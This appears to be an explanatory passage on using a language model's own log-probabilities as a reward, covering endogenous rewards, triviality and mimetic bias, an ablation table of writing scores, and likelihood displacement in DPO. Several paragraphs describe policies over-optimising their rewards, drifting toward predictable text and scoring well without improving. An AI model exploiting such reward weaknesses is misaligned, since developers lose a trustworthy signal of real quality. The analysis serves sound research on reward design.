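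A single language model's probabilities can also serve as a reward, with no second model and no preference data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call this an endogenous reward. They prove that the logits of a model trained to predict the next token solve a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the training text plays the part of expert behaviour. Treating the logits as Q-values gives

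r(token) = α log π(token | prefix) + V(prefix) − V(prefix with token)

where V(prefix) = α log Σ exp(logit/α), summed over the vocabulary, and α is a positive constant. Over a complete response, all the V terms cancel except the first, which depends only on the prompt:

r(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

For a given prompt, the endogenous reward therefore ranks complete responses in the same order as the reference-free score. It measures how typical a response is of the model's training, not the effect of preference tuning.

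On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2%, about the same as the 70.1% scored by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model. The reference-free scores of the Tulu 2.5 policies were at chance on this benchmark, so the result depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has also had preference tuning, so it is a poor test of the claim that next-token prediction alone produces a good reward.

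Li and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's endogenous reward to train the model itself with reinforcement learning. Its average on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In their published example, the original model drifted into nonsense and stray Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. Much of the gain could come from training that makes typical text more probable and so suppresses such lapses. A control run with an uninformative reward would help separate this effect from better reasoning.

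Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far a model falls short of the expert. For a response of H tokens, the limit grows with H² for the original model and with H after reinforcement learning. The smaller limit is encouraging but doesn't prove that the trained model is better. They also show that a second round of reinforcement learning would bring no further benefit, and warn that the model could reinforce its own biases.

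In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (April 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues found such a bias, which they call triviality bias, in writing tasks. Models trained on their own log-probabilities moved towards predictable, repetitive text. This happens because, if the reward for a token is its log-probability under a fixed model, the best strategy is to choose the most probable token at each point. A penalty for moving away from the original model weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With equal weights on the reward and the penalty, the optimal policy squares the original probabilities and rescales them, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1.

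The correction compares a generalist model, π_b, with a specialist, π_s, which is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing:

r(token) = log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log( π_s / π_b )

The log-ratio rewards words that are more characteristic of good writing than of text in general. The factor (1 − π_s)^λ shrinks this bonus for words to which the specialist assigns a probability near 1, and k scales the bonus. The ratio has the same form as an implicit reward, but it comes from examples rather than preferences.

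Removing parts of the formula shows what each contributes. The table gives unweighted averages of the nine writing scores that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Language-model judges assigned all of the scores.

| Reward used after fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3 |
| Log-probability only | 74.2 |
| Log-probability plus weighted log-ratio | 75.9 |
| Log-probability plus unweighted log-ratio | 72.3 |
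| Weighted log-ratio only | 68.3 |

Even the biased reward improves on fine-tuning alone, and the correction adds a further gain nearly as large. Training on the log-ratio alone makes the model worse than it was at the start. One likely cause is that ratios of very small probabilities can be huge. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gets a log-ratio of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token that goes from 30% to 60%. The first token is still very unlikely, so the log-probability term penalises it.

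*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a related problem affects reasoning, where endogenous rewards favour likely statements over logically sound ones. It calls this mimetic bias. Its remedy is to compare the model with a consensus of the model's own solutions that pass a final check, which reintroduces some evidence from outside the model's probabilities.

### Which weaknesses belong to the log-ratio

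Gao and colleagues' experiments show that explicit reward models also suffer from over-optimisation. Both kinds of scorer can learn to score longer answers higher if annotators favour them, and both can become unreliable when the policy moves away from their training data. Updating the scorer or checking outputs against an independent source could help with either kind.

Likelihood displacement is a problem for the log-ratio but not for an explicit reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss requires only that these two have equal log-ratios. If the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimise the loss, but so do 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. In the second case, the third response has a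 log-ratio of about +1.1 and the others about −4.2, although no annotator judged the third. An explicit reward model's score for the third response would also be arbitrary, but lowering the other two scores would not raise it.

The implicit reward also can't show whether its own policy is improving. Its average over the policy's own outputs equals β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) by definition, so it rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference model, even after output quality has peaked. An explicit reward model can also overrate outputs that are getting worse, but its average score isn't tied to the policy's distance from the reference model. A developer using the implicit reward therefore needs a separate judge to tell whether the policy has improved.
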